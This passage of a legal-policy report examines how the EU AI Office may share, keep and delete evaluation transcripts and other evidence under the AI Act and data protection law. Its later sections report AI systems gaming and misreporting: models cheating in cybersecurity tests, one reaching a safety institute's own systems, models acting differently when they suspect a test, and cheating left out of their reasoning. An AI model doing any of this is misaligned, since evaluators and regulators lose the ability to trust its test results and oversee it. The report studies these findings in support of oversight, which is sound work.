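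On 17 July 2026, nine days after the EU institutions signed the Omnibus, the EDPB (2026) asked the Commission to propose a legal basis for regulators in different fields to exchange information relevant to enforcement, including confidential information. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, said that working with other digital regulators had shown the need for stronger legislation.

The Board's call implies that EU law has no general rule of this kind, so a regulator has to find a specific provision, such as Article 77, for each exchange. Sharing without one can still be lawful, since personal data may pass the compatibility test and a company can agree to the disclosure of its secrets. The Board's members would benefit from the change, but they also enforce the limits on sharing personal data, so their request is good evidence that the present rules obstruct even authorities that know them well.

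The EDPB and the Commission have promised joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR. In January, the joint opinion said they were expected later in the year. In June, Roccia (2026) wrote in *A view from Brussels* that a draft could come soon and the final version might follow by the end of the year. No draft had appeared by early December. The guidelines may not cover exchanges between authorities anyway, because an EDPB legal officer quoted by Roccia listed their subjects as transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. Comparable work on other laws has moved faster. For example, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) became final in September.

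### Showing the evidence to the accused company

If the European Commission intends to fine a model provider, it must let the provider see the evidence and reply. Under Article 8 of the Commission's implementing regulation, the provider can ask for access once it has received the preliminary findings. It then receives every document mentioned in those findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out.

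The company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see much more. The Commission generally gives the unredacted documents on its file to a limited number of them, whose names it has received in advance. They may not be the company's employees, and they may not show the documents to anyone who has not signed the terms of disclosure. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must promptly tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access. The outside team has a week after receiving the documents to ask for a version without secrets that it can show the company.

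Article 8(10) allows documents from the file to be used only in the proceedings concerned, or in related court or administrative proceedings about the AI Act. A provider that learned from the file how a competitor tests its models could not use that knowledge to improve its own tests, or attach the competitor's report to a patent lawsuit.

The right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents. The Commission should not treat transcripts of its own tests as internal documents, because the provider may have had to switch off its logs and would then have no other way to check what happened in run 412. The Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement under the regulation, and a technical expert bound by the terms of disclosure could examine the full transcripts.

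Article 9 protects the owners of confidential information. The Commission can require whoever supplied a document to mark the confidential parts, justify each claim and provide a redacted version. If the supplier does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission decides to disclose information despite a confidentiality claim, the claimant has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

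These rules protect people mentioned in the file less well than the parties that submitted the documents. A user whose conversation is in an incident report did not supply the document to the Commission, so nobody has to ask her what is confidential. The main exception to unredacted access also weighs the harm to the party that submitted the document, not the harm to her. The Commission still has to follow the data protection principles when it discloses her conversation, and it can choose to give access only to redacted documents. It can avoid most of the problem by putting only the relevant extract in the file.

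### A transcript that reveals a crime

Suppose one of the three user conversations shows that a man told the model to break into his former employer's payroll system and pay him €40,000. The AI Office obtained the conversation to study how the model behaves when it can use a command line, but it now has evidence of a theft.

National law might clearly settle whether a market surveillance authority can pass evidence to another authority. In France, for example, public officials who learn of an offence through their work must inform the prosecutor. The GDPR allows such a law to replace the compatibility test. The AI Office cannot rely on a national law of this kind, and the EU's staff rules on reporting wrongdoing concern fraud, corruption and similar conduct that harms the EU's own interests.

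The office therefore has to apply the five factors, and most of them count against sending the conversation. The data concerns a criminal offence, the man had no dealings with the office, and he could go to prison. But the theft is part of the incident the office is investigating, and Recital 50 of the GDPR describes reporting a possible crime in an individual case as a legitimate interest. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interest as their legal ground for official tasks, but the recital shows that legislators did not regard such reports as abnormal.

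The office's safest course is to tell the police that the provider holds a relevant record, without sending the text. The police can then obtain it from the provider under criminal procedure, with any required court order. Even this short notice contains personal data, so the office should record its reasons. If the conversation showed that someone's life was in immediate danger, the office could justify sending the necessary details at once. It could not search the other 22 conversations for crimes, because that would be a new collection of personal data unrelated to its task.

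### A privacy breach found during a safety test

In another test, which the office runs itself through an API, the model writes out a real patient's name, address and diagnosis. This may mean the provider trained the model on medical records unlawfully, which is a matter for a data protection authority.

The AI Office can examine a data protection problem to some extent, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but it cannot enforce the GDPR against the provider. It is doubtful that another authority could obtain the evidence under Article 77 of the Act, since the evidence concerns a general-purpose model and is held by the office.

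Here the compatibility test favours disclosure. The new purpose is to protect the patient whose data leaked, and she would probably expect an authority that discovered the leak to report it. The office does not need to include her diagnosis, because a data protection authority can repeat the evaluation if it knows the prompt, the model version and how often the answer appeared. The authority can then use its own powers to question the provider. The office should avoid attaching the provider's confidential account of its training data, because no provision clearly allows this and the authority can request that account itself.

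The two authorities may later disagree on the law. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Alphabet to share Google Search data with competing search engines and concluded that the users would be anonymous to the recipients. According to European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* (2026), a national data protection authority could still find that the users were identifiable, and no settled procedure exists for resolving such a conflict. A data protection authority could similarly disagree with the AI Office if the Office accepted a provider's argument that memorised details were too fragmentary to identify anyone.

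### A foreign institute asks for 1,000 transcripts

An AI safety institute outside the EU is studying how models misuse command lines and asks the AI Office for all 1,000 agent transcripts. The office received only 257 of them through its three-stage request. It cannot demand the other 743 on the institute's behalf, because Article 78(2) limits requests to what the office strictly needs for its own work.

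Sharing the 257 transcripts with a foreign authority must also meet the conditions of Article 78(5). The exchange must be necessary, and the EU or the member state must have an arrangement with that authority that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The recipient must also be a "regulatory authority", which excludes many safety institutes because they do research and cannot give companies orders. If the provider consents to the exchange, the secrecy of its own information is no longer an obstacle, but its consent does not cover personal data.

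The EU's rules on transfers abroad apply to personal data in the transcripts. The Commission has issued adequacy decisions for some countries, recognising their data protection as good enough. Article 47 of the 2018 regulation allows an EU institution to transfer data on the basis of such a decision only to carry out its own tasks. The office might meet this condition if it asked the institute to check its analysis, but not if it supplied material for the institute's own research.

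Under the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, replacing names with codes might make the transcripts anonymous for an institute that could neither undo the coding nor identify people by other means. But if the office could still demand the key, the transcripts would probably remain personal data for the office, which would need a legal ground to send them. Coding the names of users and testers would also not hide other people described in a transcript.

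If the office refuses to share the transcripts, it can still share test tasks and scoring instructions that it wrote itself, as long as they reveal nothing confidential about the provider. The institute can run these on models it has access to. It can also ask the provider for the transcripts directly. If the office needs the institute's expertise, it could consider appointing some of the institute's staff as independent experts, but they could use the transcripts only for the office's evaluation.

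### Purposes that are too broad or too narrow

All these decisions involve comparing a new use with the purpose the office stated in its request. If that purpose was "to ensure the safety of AI", almost any later use would look compatible, and neither the provider nor the users could have predicted what would happen to their information. A court is unlikely to accept such a broad purpose. The Latvian tax judgment requires an authority to state its purpose clearly, so one this broad may make the original collection and every later use unlawful.

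A purpose that is too narrow can also hinder safety. Suppose the office asked for transcripts solely to learn whether the model deletes files without permission, and one of them shows the model explaining how to make a nerve agent. Reusing any personal data would probably be compatible, since the same authority would be applying the same law to the same model. The provider could still argue, citing *Dow Benelux*, that the office may not use the transcript as evidence about chemical weapons. The office could open a second inquiry and request the transcript again, but the model would stay on sale in the meantime.

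The delay matters most in an emergency. The European Commission can order interim measures against a model, including keeping it off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests an infringement at first sight. A provider would probably challenge such an order if the main evidence for it came from a request about deleted files. Article 78(2) adds another risk because it ties deletion to the purpose for which the authority obtained the data. An official who closed the first inquiry and deleted its records before sending the new request could destroy the only sign of the more serious danger.

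The office can avoid both mistakes by stating its purpose in terms of the provider's duty under Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks, and naming the risk that led it to choose these records. It can add that it will follow up any other systemic risk the records reveal. The named risk still determines which transcripts the office may request, so the broader purpose does not let it collect more of them. The broader purpose would cover the nerve agent but not the payroll theft, which the office would still have to assess separately.

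## How long the evidence may be kept

Neither data protection law nor the AI Act sets a fixed deadline for a regulator to delete its evidence. Under both the storage limitation principle and Article 78(2) of the AI Act, the deletion date depends on why the regulator needs the evidence, so the AI Office has to work out the date itself from the purpose it stated in its request.

### A copy that nobody deleted

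The leading case on storage limitation is *Digi*, about a Hungarian internet provider that copied customer records into a test database. According to Lexxion's *CJEU Rules on Purpose Limitation and Storage Limitation*, Digi made the copy in April 2018 after a technical fault, and the database held about a third of its customer data. In September 2019 an ethical hacker broke into the database and told Digi, which reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the authority reasoned that Digi had finished its tests but kept identifiable data for almost a year and a half without a purpose, and that its failure to delete the database directly allowed the breach.

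Digi still lawfully held the same data in its main customer database, so the Hungarian court asked whether keeping a second copy could break the rules at all. In Case C-77/21, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2022), the CJEU held that copying data to run tests and correct errors could be compatible with the original purpose. But Digi could keep the copy only for as long as the testing and correction required, even though it still had the right to hold the original.

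A safety regulator makes many copies of evidence that it needs for only part of a case. If the AI Office loads 257 transcripts onto a separate server so that an AI model can grade them, the office no longer needs that copy once staff have checked the grades, even if the case stays open for years. Nor does it need the copies it sent to a translator or an independent expert once their work is finished.

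The 2018 regulation allows an EU institution to store personal data for longer if it uses the data solely for archiving in the public interest, for scientific or historical research, or for statistics, with safeguards such as pseudonymisation. Because it may use the data solely for these purposes, the office cannot use an archive to store evidence for its next investigation.

The Commission keeps some of its files permanently and, according to its *Document management policy*, opens its historical archives to the public after 30 years. *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/2121* justifies leaving personal data in archived records on the ground that erasing it would undermine the archive's authenticity. These exceptions apply only to storage limitation, and Article 78(2) has no exception for research, though it requires deletion "in accordance with applicable Union or national law", which may leave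 room for the EU's archiving rules. The office could reasonably archive its decisions and reasons, which a historian would probably want most, and delete the transcripts.

### When the office still needs the evidence

The office needs its evidence while an inquiry is open. If the Commission sends the provider preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, and its outside lawyers and experts can generally see every document in the file. This includes documents the Commission does not rely on, because they may help the defence. Before the Commission sends the findings, the office can remove plainly irrelevant material, keeping a note of what it removed. After that, it should not delete anything from the file.

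The Commission still needs the evidence while the EU courts can review its decision. A provider has two months, plus ten days for distance, to challenge a fine in the General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so they may want to see the evidence behind it. A decision to drop a case can also end up in court. For example, a company that builds products on the model might sue if it complained to the Commission and the Commission closed the case without a fine.

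The European Commission can also reopen closed proceedings under Article 6(2) of its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 if, for example, the provider breaks its commitments, the closing decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. The provision sets no deadline for reopening, which could be read as allowing the office to keep every closed file indefinitely.

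But these proceedings exist to decide on a fine, and the Commission cannot fine a provider for old conduct once the limitation period has ended. If a model's risks have changed, the office will mostly need new tests. It has a better reason to keep the provider's original answers, because it could not otherwise show that they were misleading. Supplying false information is also a separate infringement with its own limitation period.

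### A timeline from 2026 to 2045

The Commission can fine a model provider within five years of the conduct, under Article 10 of the implementing regulation. For example, a provider might commit a single infringement by giving the AI Office false information on 1 September 2026. Under Article 12, the five years would start on the next working day, 2 September, and end at the beginning of September 2031.

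Any step the Commission takes to investigate the conduct starts a new five-year period. The regulation's examples are requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. A request for information in March 2027 therefore moves the deadline to March 2032. This extends the deadline by only about six months, because the new period replaces what was left of the old one.

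These restarts cannot extend the deadline beyond twice the original period, or ten years, which in this case means September 2036. If the Commission takes no further step after March 2027, it loses the power to impose a fine in March 2032. The table assumes that it takes another step shortly before then.

| Date | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | The provider gives false information | The Commission can impose a fine until September 2031 |
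| March 2027 | The AI Office requests information | The deadline moves to March 2032 |
| November 2031 | The Commission requests access to the model | The deadline moves to September 2036, the outer limit |
| June 2036 | The Commission fines the provider, which goes to court | The limitation period stops running while the case is pending |
| 2040 | The fine becomes final | The Commission no longer needs the evidence, and has five years to collect |
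| 2045 | The collection period ends, unless something has extended it | The Commission no longer needs the decision to collect the fine |

The office would have needed the evidence for 14 years. During the last five, it would need only the decision, proof that it notified the provider, and the payment records. Under the EU treaties, a national authority that enforces a Commission fine checks only that the decision is authentic, so nobody has to prove the infringement again. The collection period can last beyond 2045, because each attempt to enforce payment restarts it and Article 11 sets no outer limit. It also stops running while the Commission allows the provider time to pay.

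The office should read the judgment before deleting the evidence. If the court annuls the fine for a procedural mistake, the Commission may be able to correct the mistake and impose the fine again using the same evidence. In this example the Commission would have to act quickly, because only a few weeks or months of the limitation period were left when the provider sued.

The clock stops while "the decision of the Commission" is before the EU courts. This wording clearly covers a challenge to the fine, but it is less clear whether it covers a challenge to an earlier decision, such as a demand for access to the model. If it doesn't, a provider could use up several of the ten years by litigating over access.

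Many real infringements will last longer than a day. A provider is arguably breaking Article 55 for as long as it offers a model without assessing the model's risks, and the five years start only when a continuing infringement stops. If the provider in the illustrative file corrected its testing in December 2027, the Commission could impose a fine until December 2032 without taking any further step. With further steps, it could do so until December 2037 at the latest, unless a court case paused the limitation period.

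These periods apply to the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models. National law generally sets the limitation period for fines by national market surveillance authorities, so two authorities with copies of the same report may have to delete them at different times.

### Whether to keep everything for ten years

An official might conclude that keeping every file for ten years is the simplest policy, since one rule is easier to apply than a separate judgment about each file. The Commission may still be able to impose a fine in year nine, and nobody can tell in advance which records will matter. If the office discovered in 2031 that a provider had misled it in 2026, it would want the provider's original answers.

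This argument is weak because a limitation period only sets the last date on which a fine is possible. The office needs a record until then only if the record bears on conduct it is considering punishing. If it reviews a model, finds nothing wrong and closes the case, but keeps hundreds of transcripts in case a suspicion arises later, it has no specific purpose for them yet. Ten years would also be too short in the example above, where the office needed the evidence for 14 years.

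The EDPS has rejected similar reasoning. In 2023 it reviewed a revised version of the Commission's common retention list, which sets out how long departments keep each type of file. The Commission proposed keeping staff files for at least 100 years after recruitment, citing cases such as officials whose child remains dependent for life. In his letter *Third revision of the Common Retention List of the European Commission*, Cervera Navas (2023), writing as acting head of the EDPS secretariat, replied that exceptional cases cannot justify a general retention period. He accepted that the Commission may keep personal data for a time to prove it acted properly, but called keeping the data beyond the time limits for appeals or complaints "clearly in violation" of the storage limitation principle.

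By the same reasoning, requests to revise a judgment are too rare to justify keeping the evidence for a long time in every case. A party can ask the Court of Justice for a revision up to ten years after the judgment if it discovers a decisive fact that nobody knew at the time.

The Commission shortened some retention periods after the EDPS questioned them. It had extended the period for files on foreign trade and trade defence from five years to ten. When the EDPS asked why, the Commission looked into it and decided that five was enough. These files are fairly comparable to confidential AI evaluation data, since trade defence investigations also involve companies' confidential information. The Commission also cut the period for the personal data of people who lead group visits from five years to two. The EDPS accepted a longer period for requests to use the European emblem, which the Commission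 keeps for five years instead of two so that it can check for repeated requests.

The letter covers only personal data, so a provider could not rely on it directly to get its 120 pages of documentation deleted. But Article 78(2) also makes deletion depend on whether the material is still needed, and a court would probably expect the office to justify keeping those pages too.

A better policy is to decide at the close of the case which records to keep. If the office still suspects an infringement, it can keep the records relevant to it for five years from its last investigative step. It can delete the rest once the time for challenging the closing decision has passed. The office should not send a provider a routine question every few years to restart the five-year period, because each request must be strictly necessary and extending a deadline does not help to assess a risk.

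### What providers have to keep

Providers, unlike regulators, have fixed retention periods. Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation, quality management records and certain other documents for ten years after they put the system on the market. Article 19 requires them to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Both duties are among the high-risk rules that the Omnibus postponed.

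For general-purpose models, the Act's ten-year rule applies to providers based outside the EU. Article 54 requires most of them to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Providers based anywhere can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, and those that do promise to keep their model documentation, including earlier versions, for ten years after release. Signatories with the most capable models also promise to keep descriptions of their safety evaluations and results for at least ten years, and documentation of serious incidents for at least five.

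These duties and promises can help the office justify deleting evidence early. After closing a case and deleting the 120 pages, it can ask the provider for them again if it needs them. It should keep a hash of the file so it can tell whether the provider later sends a different version.

An office that deletes its transcripts cannot assume that the provider still has them, because the provider's ten years run from the model's release and the Commission's deadlines run from the infringement. If the provider in the timeline released its model in March 2026, its promise would end in March 2036, three months before the fine and about four years before it became final. The promise also covers descriptions and results more clearly than full transcripts. The code requires providers' reports to the AI Office to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation,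 but five samples cannot replace 1,000 transcripts.

Storage limitation also applies to providers. The code may justify keeping an evaluation report for ten years, but it does not justify keeping every user's conversation that long.

### The Commission's retention schedule

The common retention list does not settle how long the AI Office may keep personal data. In its letter to the Commission, *Fourth revision of the common retention list* (2026), the EDPS welcomes a new introductory note explaining that the list governs files and does not directly determine how long the Commission may keep the personal data in them. The Commission told the EDPS that it documents those periods, and the reasons for them, in its records of processing, the register of how an EU institution handles personal data.

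The European Commission does not appear to have published a privacy notice or retention period specifically for its enforcement of the AI Act, although the AI Office has been sending formal requests since August 2026. The Commission does have privacy notices for similar work. Its *Legal framework* page for competition policy links to separate notices for antitrust, merger, State aid, Digital Markets Act and foreign subsidies cases, and it has published a privacy statement on its activities under the Digital Services Act.

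The Digital Services Act is probably the best guide to what the AI Office will do, because the same Commission department enforces both laws. *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/628* (2025) sets out how investigators under that Act handle personal data. They may still process the data after a case closes, for example to monitor compliance or decide whether to open a new investigation. The decision does not set a retention period in years and refers to the records of processing instead. When the period ends, the Commission must delete the data, anonymise it or transfer it to the archives, though under the AI Act anonymising a transcript would not be enough.

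A decision of this kind also lets the Commission restrict people's rights, such as the right to see their data, when exercising those rights would endanger an investigation. The EDPS's online list of *Supervisory Opinions* shows that it reviewed draft decisions for the Digital Markets Act and the foreign subsidies rules in April 2026. As of mid-2026, the list contained no equivalent for the AI Act.

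The Commission can be more specific. Under *Commission Decision (EU) 2018/1996* (2018) on trade defence, it keeps personal data for five years from the end of an investigation. People can therefore see how long the period lasts and when it starts, which Cervera Navas asked the Commission to make clear for every entry in the retention list. A similar notice for the AI Act would have to define the end of an investigation. For a fine, that should be the day it becomes final, because a period starting with the Commission's decision could run out during an appeal.

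### Deleting the illustrative file

The office can delete some of its evidence during the inquiry and should delete most of the rest at the end. The end is when a fine becomes final or, if there is no fine, when the time for a challenge and any limitation period the office is relying on have both passed. The third column assumes that the office copied all 257 transcripts.

| Part of the file | During the inquiry | At the end |
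|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | Delete the copies made for grading once staff have checked the grades | Delete the 257 transcripts and the item-level results |
| Testers | Keep the two testers' names apart from their coded scores | Delete the names, the codes and the interview notes |
| Novice trial | Leave the individual records with the provider and confirm that the enclave has erased its copy | Delete the success counts; keep the office's own analysis code |
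| Incident report | Delete the parts of the three conversations that the office did not select for its file | Delete the extracts |
| Model documentation | Return or delete irrelevant pages before sending preliminary findings | Delete the 120 pages and keep a hash of them while a reopening is possible |

The office can remove sensitive personal data from a file before the rest reaches the end of its retention period, using a procedure in the Commission's retention list known as T9. It could remove the user's conversation about her illness this way if it closed the case without relying on that conversation.

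Users can also ask the office to delete their data, but it can refuse while it needs the data for its official task or for legal claims. Under Article 20 of the 2018 regulation, someone who needs the data for a legal claim can instead ask an institution to keep it after the institution no longer needs it. A user suing the provider over the incident might depend on the office's extract, particularly if the provider has already deleted its logs.

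Before deleting anything, the office should check that no court case, reopening or request from an affected person is pending. It then has to find the other copies, including backups, email attachments and files held by experts. A national authority that received a document for its own investigation may still need it, so the office should tell that authority about the deletion but not assume that the authority must delete its copy too.

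Finally, the office should record what it deleted, when and why. An entry such as "257 transcripts, deleted on 4 May 2033, fine final since 12 February" lets it show that it followed the rules without preserving the transcripts' contents. It can also keep its published decision, and the test tasks and scoring instructions it wrote, unless they reveal the provider's secrets.

### Deleting too early and forgetting to delete

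The most damaging mistake is to delete evidence while the provider can still appeal. Suppose the Commission fines the provider in early June 2030, and an official deletes the transcripts in July because the inquiry is over. The provider has until mid-August to challenge the fine in court. If it does, the Commission will have only a summary to support its finding that 35 runs were unsafe, and the provider's lawyers can dispute that summary.

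The Commission has lost a case in a similar way. In 1990 it fined the Belgian chemicals company Solvay over its conduct in the market for soda ash. The courts annulled those decisions because the Commission had not authenticated them properly, and it adopted new ones in 2000. By then it had mislaid whole sections of its file. In *Solvay v Commission* (2011), the Court of Justice annulled the new decisions because Solvay had not been able to see the file and the missing sections might have contained something useful to its defence. The Commission lost the documents by accident, but an office that deleted its safe transcripts on purpose could expect a similar argument.

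Keeping evidence too long is an easier mistake to make than deleting it too soon, because nothing happens at first. Once a case closes, its staff move to other work, and nobody is left who knows why the office kept the file. Digi learned that it still had its test database only when the hacker told it. A forgotten set of transcripts could be more dangerous than a customer list because it may show how to bypass a model's safeguards.

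Software that deletes every file on a fixed date would prevent the second mistake but make the first more likely. The office needs a system that flags each file when its date arrives and blocks deletion as soon as anyone goes to court. Someone has to review the dates regularly, since each investigative step can move them. Under the Digital Services Act decision, the Commission must review any restriction on people's rights every six months and when it closes the file. The AI Office could review its evidence on the same schedule.

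## Whether the reduced file still supports a risk judgement

By the time the AI Office closes a case, the limits on requesting, copying and keeping data leave it with far less than the provider's full test records. A summary of the scores is not enough to defend a risk judgement. For unsafe behaviour that a model shows fairly often, the Office usually has enough if it keeps the item-level results, the transcripts of the unsafe runs, a random sample of the other transcripts and a copy of the test software. For behaviour that is very rare and very harmful, no sample of a reasonable size is enough.

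### What the office needs the file for

Many judgements about risk start from a rate, such as 31 unsafe runs in 1,000. The office must be able to recompute that rate and check that the graders marked the runs correctly. It also has to know whether the test was valid, since a run can go wrong because a tool broke or the task was impossible. It may want to compare the model with a later version. If the provider goes to court, the office has to convince judges who never saw the tests.

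| What the office keeps | Recompute the rate | Check the grading | Check the test | Compare with a later model | Defend the finding in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | No, only repeat it | No | No | Averages only | Weakly |
| Item-level results | Yes, and leave out faulty tasks | Only notice odd patterns | Only notice odd patterns | Task by task, if the grader is the same | The arithmetic, but not what the model did |
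| Coded transcripts and item-level results | Yes | Yes, unless the coding removed something relevant | Mostly | Yes, by grading both models again | Usually |
| All original records and the test software | Yes | Yes | Yes, including by repeating the test | Yes | Yes |

The office gains most when it moves from scores to transcripts, as a simpler version of the illustrative file makes clear.

### Sixteen missed runs

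In this version, also invented, the office has not yet read any of the runs that the provider marked safe. The provider reports 31 unsafe runs in 1,000, a rate of 3.1%. Allowing for chance, the model's underlying rate is probably between 2.2% and 4.4% (a 95% interval). Anyone can calculate that range from the two counts, so even a one-line summary is enough if it includes them.

Now suppose that the grader, an AI model that the provider used to score the runs, missed 16 unsafe runs among the 969 it marked safe. The true count would be 47, or 4.7%, above the top of the range. The range allows for chance variation in how often the tested model misbehaved, but not for grading errors. The office could not discover these errors from the summary or the item-level results, because both contain only the grader's marks.

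If the office kept a random sample of 100 of the 969 transcripts, the sample would have about a 17% chance of containing none of the 16. With a sample of 300, that chance would fall to about 0.3%. A sample of 165 would give the office a 95% chance of holding at least one.

These figures hold only if the reader recognises every unsafe run. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) bases its sampling plan on the cautious assumption that human readers catch 80% of the problems they look for. At that rate, an office with 100 transcripts would miss the grader's error about 25% of the time.

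The office also needs to know how large the error is. A sample of 300 would contain about five of the missed runs, from which the office could infer that the grader missed between 7 and 35 runs in total. The share of unsafe runs in the test would then be between 3.8% and 6.6%. That range is wide, but all of it is above the provider's 3.1%.

### Cases in which transcripts changed the result

Researchers have found errors of this kind in public tests. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined 13 models' results on τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether a model can work as an airline's customer service agent. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed and tasks on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Then they gave AI judges the instructions, transcripts and reference answers, asked them whether each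 result should count as correct, and checked every task by hand.

Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the airline's policy, which the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the share of tasks that a model would solve five times out of five rose, on average, from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise comes from the method, because the search began with tasks that nearly every model failed, and removing such tasks raises the average even if they are sound. But the faults were real, and another team had independently found many of them. The researchers could pick out the suspicious tasks from item-level results, but they needed the transcripts to tell whether the task or the model was at fault.

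The transcripts also showed a safety difference that the scores did not. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports a fault in the grading process. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, had run nine models on an airline test of the same family with two control programs. A general-purpose program scored 13 percentage points lower than one written for the test. But the test's software graded a run only if the conversation ended in a certain way, and the general-purpose program often ended it differently. The software graded 98% of the specialised program's runs but only 51%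 of the general-purpose program's, and recorded the rest as failures.

Liu graded the missing runs by the test's own rule, without rerunning any model. The general-purpose program's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap closed. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database alone, so some of those passes are weak evidence of ability. But 23 ungraded runs made the exact database change that the task required. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error on their own archive within five weeks.

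The leaderboard's team had already used an AI model to answer questions about 2,184 of its transcripts, on matters such as tool use and attempts to game the test (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). The team's work led it to withdraw the results of a third control program, but it did not notice the ungraded runs. A first review answers only the questions that the reviewers thought of. Article 78(2) of the AI Act does not allow a regulator to keep every transcript indefinitely in case someone thinks of another question, but the office should not delete them as soon as its first review ends.

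Errors can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Mohl and colleagues mention an audit of 6,390 transcripts in which staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a model had refused roughly 30% of its tasks through the tool meant for submitting answers. Kirgis and colleagues note that such refusals are scored as failures. In a test of hacking ability, a regulator who saw only the scores might conclude that the model could not do the tasks, but a user who got past the refusals might find that it could.

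AISI also used an AI monitor to search transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for cheating, meaning actions outside the rules or scope of the task. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of detected attempts for five models, including 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). AISI regards these as minimum figures because the monitor may have missed some cases.

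In one test, AISI had accidentally set up an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. In a list of scores, that run would look like an ordinary failure.

Nearly all this evidence comes from public tests or from AISI's own, and researchers are more likely to publish an audit when they find something wrong, so the AI Office can't infer from it how often providers' confidential safety tests contain such errors. Transcripts also don't always help much. Mohl and colleagues report that in an earlier project, adding full transcripts raised the share of known flaws that one AI auditor found from 83.3% to 91.7% on one test. On another, where the auditors had only summaries of the transcripts, the gains were inconsistent. A regulator that replaces transcripts with summaries to save space or protect privacy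 may lose most of their value.

### When the transcript itself is wrong

Liu found that 68% of 2,334 airline records in the leaderboard's archive listed the grading software's actions as the agent's. The software checked results by carrying out the correct steps in the same environment, and the archive saved both sets of actions together. Fifty-eight records contained the complete correct sequence even though the agent had used no tools.

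The same fault in a safety file could lead a regulator to attribute to a model something that the test software did. The office should therefore request both the tidied transcripts and the raw logs of the runs it relies on, because the logs identify the program behind each action. Raw logs are longer and may contain more personal data, such as usernames in file paths, so the office has reason to request them for the unsafe runs but not automatically for all 1,000.

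A reader also needs to know what the test's designers intended. Mohl and colleagues found that one of their AI scanners kept reporting missing software as a fault in a test where the agent had to install that software as part of the task. Test instructions and scoring rules rarely contain personal data, so data protection law is seldom a reason to delete them. They may contain business secrets, which Article 78(1) requires the office to keep confidential, but without the instructions and rules the office could misjudge the test even if it held every transcript.

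### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. For example, AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave less safely. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest this is partly because of what the models think the test is measuring. A regulator therefore can't simply add a few points to every measured rate of unsafe behaviour to allow for suspicion.

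If the office has the transcripts, it can compare the model's behaviour in runs where it expressed suspicion of being tested with its behaviour in the other runs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model wrote in 400 of the 1,000 runs that it might be in a test, and behaved unsafely in 3 of those (0.75%) and in 28 of the other 600 (4.7%). The average of 3.1% would hide the fact that the model misbehaved about six times as often when it expressed no suspicion. The office would still have to check whether the two groups contained the same kinds of task, because a model may find easy tasks less realistic.

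The written reasoning that makes this analysis possible is becoming less reliable. AISI found that models that cheated often did not mention it in their reasoning and, when asked about it afterwards, described it as wrong less than half the time. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee AI models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The office still learns something useful when a model writes that it suspects a test, but it cannot conclude that a model suspected nothing just because it wrote nothing about it.

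### Comparing the model with its successor

Suppose the provider releases a new version, runs the same 1,000 tests, and finds 20 unsafe runs instead of 31. The office cannot say with much confidence from the two totals that the new model is safer, because a gap of 11 or more would appear by chance about 12% of the time if both were equally safe.

Item-level results allow a stronger comparison. Suppose 17 tasks went wrong for both models, 14 only for the old one and 3 only for the new one. If the models were equally safe, the 17 tasks on which they differed (14 plus 3) should divide roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The office now has good evidence of an improvement without needing any personal data.

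This comparison fails if the provider has changed the grader. Suppose a better grader finds 40 unsafe runs by the new model. The new model looks worse than the old one, which had a total of 31. But if the office has kept the old transcripts and the better grader finds 47 unsafe runs in them, there is no sign that the new model is more dangerous.

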